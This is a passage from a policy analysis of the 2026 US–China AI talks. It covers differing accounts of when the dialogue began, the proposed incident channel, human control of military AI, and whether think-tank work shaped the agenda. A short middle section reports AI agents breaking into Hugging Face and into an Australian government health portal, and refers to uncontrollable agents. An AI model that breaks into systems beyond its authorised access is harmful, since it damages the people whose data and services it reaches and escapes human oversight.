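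### The talks of 2026

Official talks resumed in 2026, but three accounts differ on when they started, and none counts the earlier talks in Geneva as the first. Wagner and Lindblad announced the launch of a dialogue on 22 May, after Trump had visited Beijing. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called the talks planned for November the first.

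Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
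|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A reader who took the term in its usual technical sense, AI far beyond human ability, would think the two governments had agreed to discuss something much more dramatic than they had.

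The agreement mostly stated an intention to set up a channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, which would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology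 under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought minimal safeguards were a good thing but had not discussed definitions.

The exchange due by November was a separate meeting. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there is no confirmed report yet that the officials met that day. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

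### Analysis or incidents?

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent's list of possible subjects for the talks included AI agents that nobody can control, which closely fits these incidents, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

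These reports cannot explain why the dialogue began, since Wagner and Lindblad reported its launch in May, before the July attack. An earlier scare over Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, may have helped. The newsletter Geopolitechs had asked whether Mythos was restarting the talks. The July attack is a better explanation for the incident channel, which the two governments announced two months later.

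On 10 November, Bessent explained the policy to the National Committee on United States–China Relations. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. In the quoted passages, he mentions no study or unofficial dialogue, although his audience of China specialists would have welcomed the reference.

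Bessent's ideas do resemble those in the reports. Fear of a misunderstanding had also led to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended talks on model evaluations. But by 2026 many people had suggested both ideas, including the companies that test the models, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Bessent's staff had read any particular report.

The closest thing to a documented link is a Chinese article on what the November talks might cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, published it in October. Its writer had spoken to a core participant in US–China Track 2 talks, to organisations that work between the two countries, and to people connected with the Chinese negotiators. The article set out three ways forward: agree on how to classify AI risks, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and place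 AI within broader exchanges that include more countries.

This shows that the same journalist talked to both groups, but not that the negotiators took their agenda from the unofficial participants. The website that republished the article also made it sound more official than it was. The website wrote in its summary that the talks "will focus on" three core subjects, whereas the article described "at least" three realistic directions.

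Many analysts commented after the September announcement, too late to influence it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo explained that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which incidents to share. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted accidents during AI research kept separate from deliberate attacks. Such advice could still affect how the channel works, because the governments had left much undecided.

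Analysts also plan their work around diplomacy. Concordia published briefs about the talks in its newsletter on 10 September, 23 September (as Xi's state visit began) and 15 October. When analysts time a brief to an upcoming summit, an outsider might wrongly think the brief helped cause the summit.

### Technical weight, trade and habit

China's strength in AI best explains the Bletchley invitation, because ministers gave that reason publicly from the start. It explains 2026 less well, because China was also a leading AI power in 2025, when Washington showed little interest in talking.

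Trade explains more about the form of the 2026 talks. Bessent and He already handled economic relations, and the September meeting that produced the AI dialogue also produced a plan to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists communication on AI risks alongside that plan and an extension of the trade truce to January 2027. Officials assembling a package could easily add talks about AI. The talks were not a reward for looser chip controls, since the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met.

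Diplomatic habit also matters. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in December. Leaders who meet that often need something to announce, and a promise to keep humans in control is easy to repeat. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan thought Trump's confidence in America's lead over China made him more comfortable approving talks, but considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely.

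The summits, the trade truce and the more dangerous AI agents all help explain why talks resumed in 2026 rather than 2025. Reports on Chinese AI safety were plentiful in both years, so they explain the timing poorly. They may have helped by giving officials ideas to use once their leaders wanted a meeting, but that would be hard to prove.

If the two governments ever publish a shared definition of "loss of control" or "AI incident", researchers can check whether officials drew on the glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua by comparing the wording, much as Matt Sheehan traced "deep synthesis" from a Tencent report into Chinese law. Shared generic words would prove little, but an unusual phrase previously found only in one of the glossaries would be the best evidence so far that officials had used this work.
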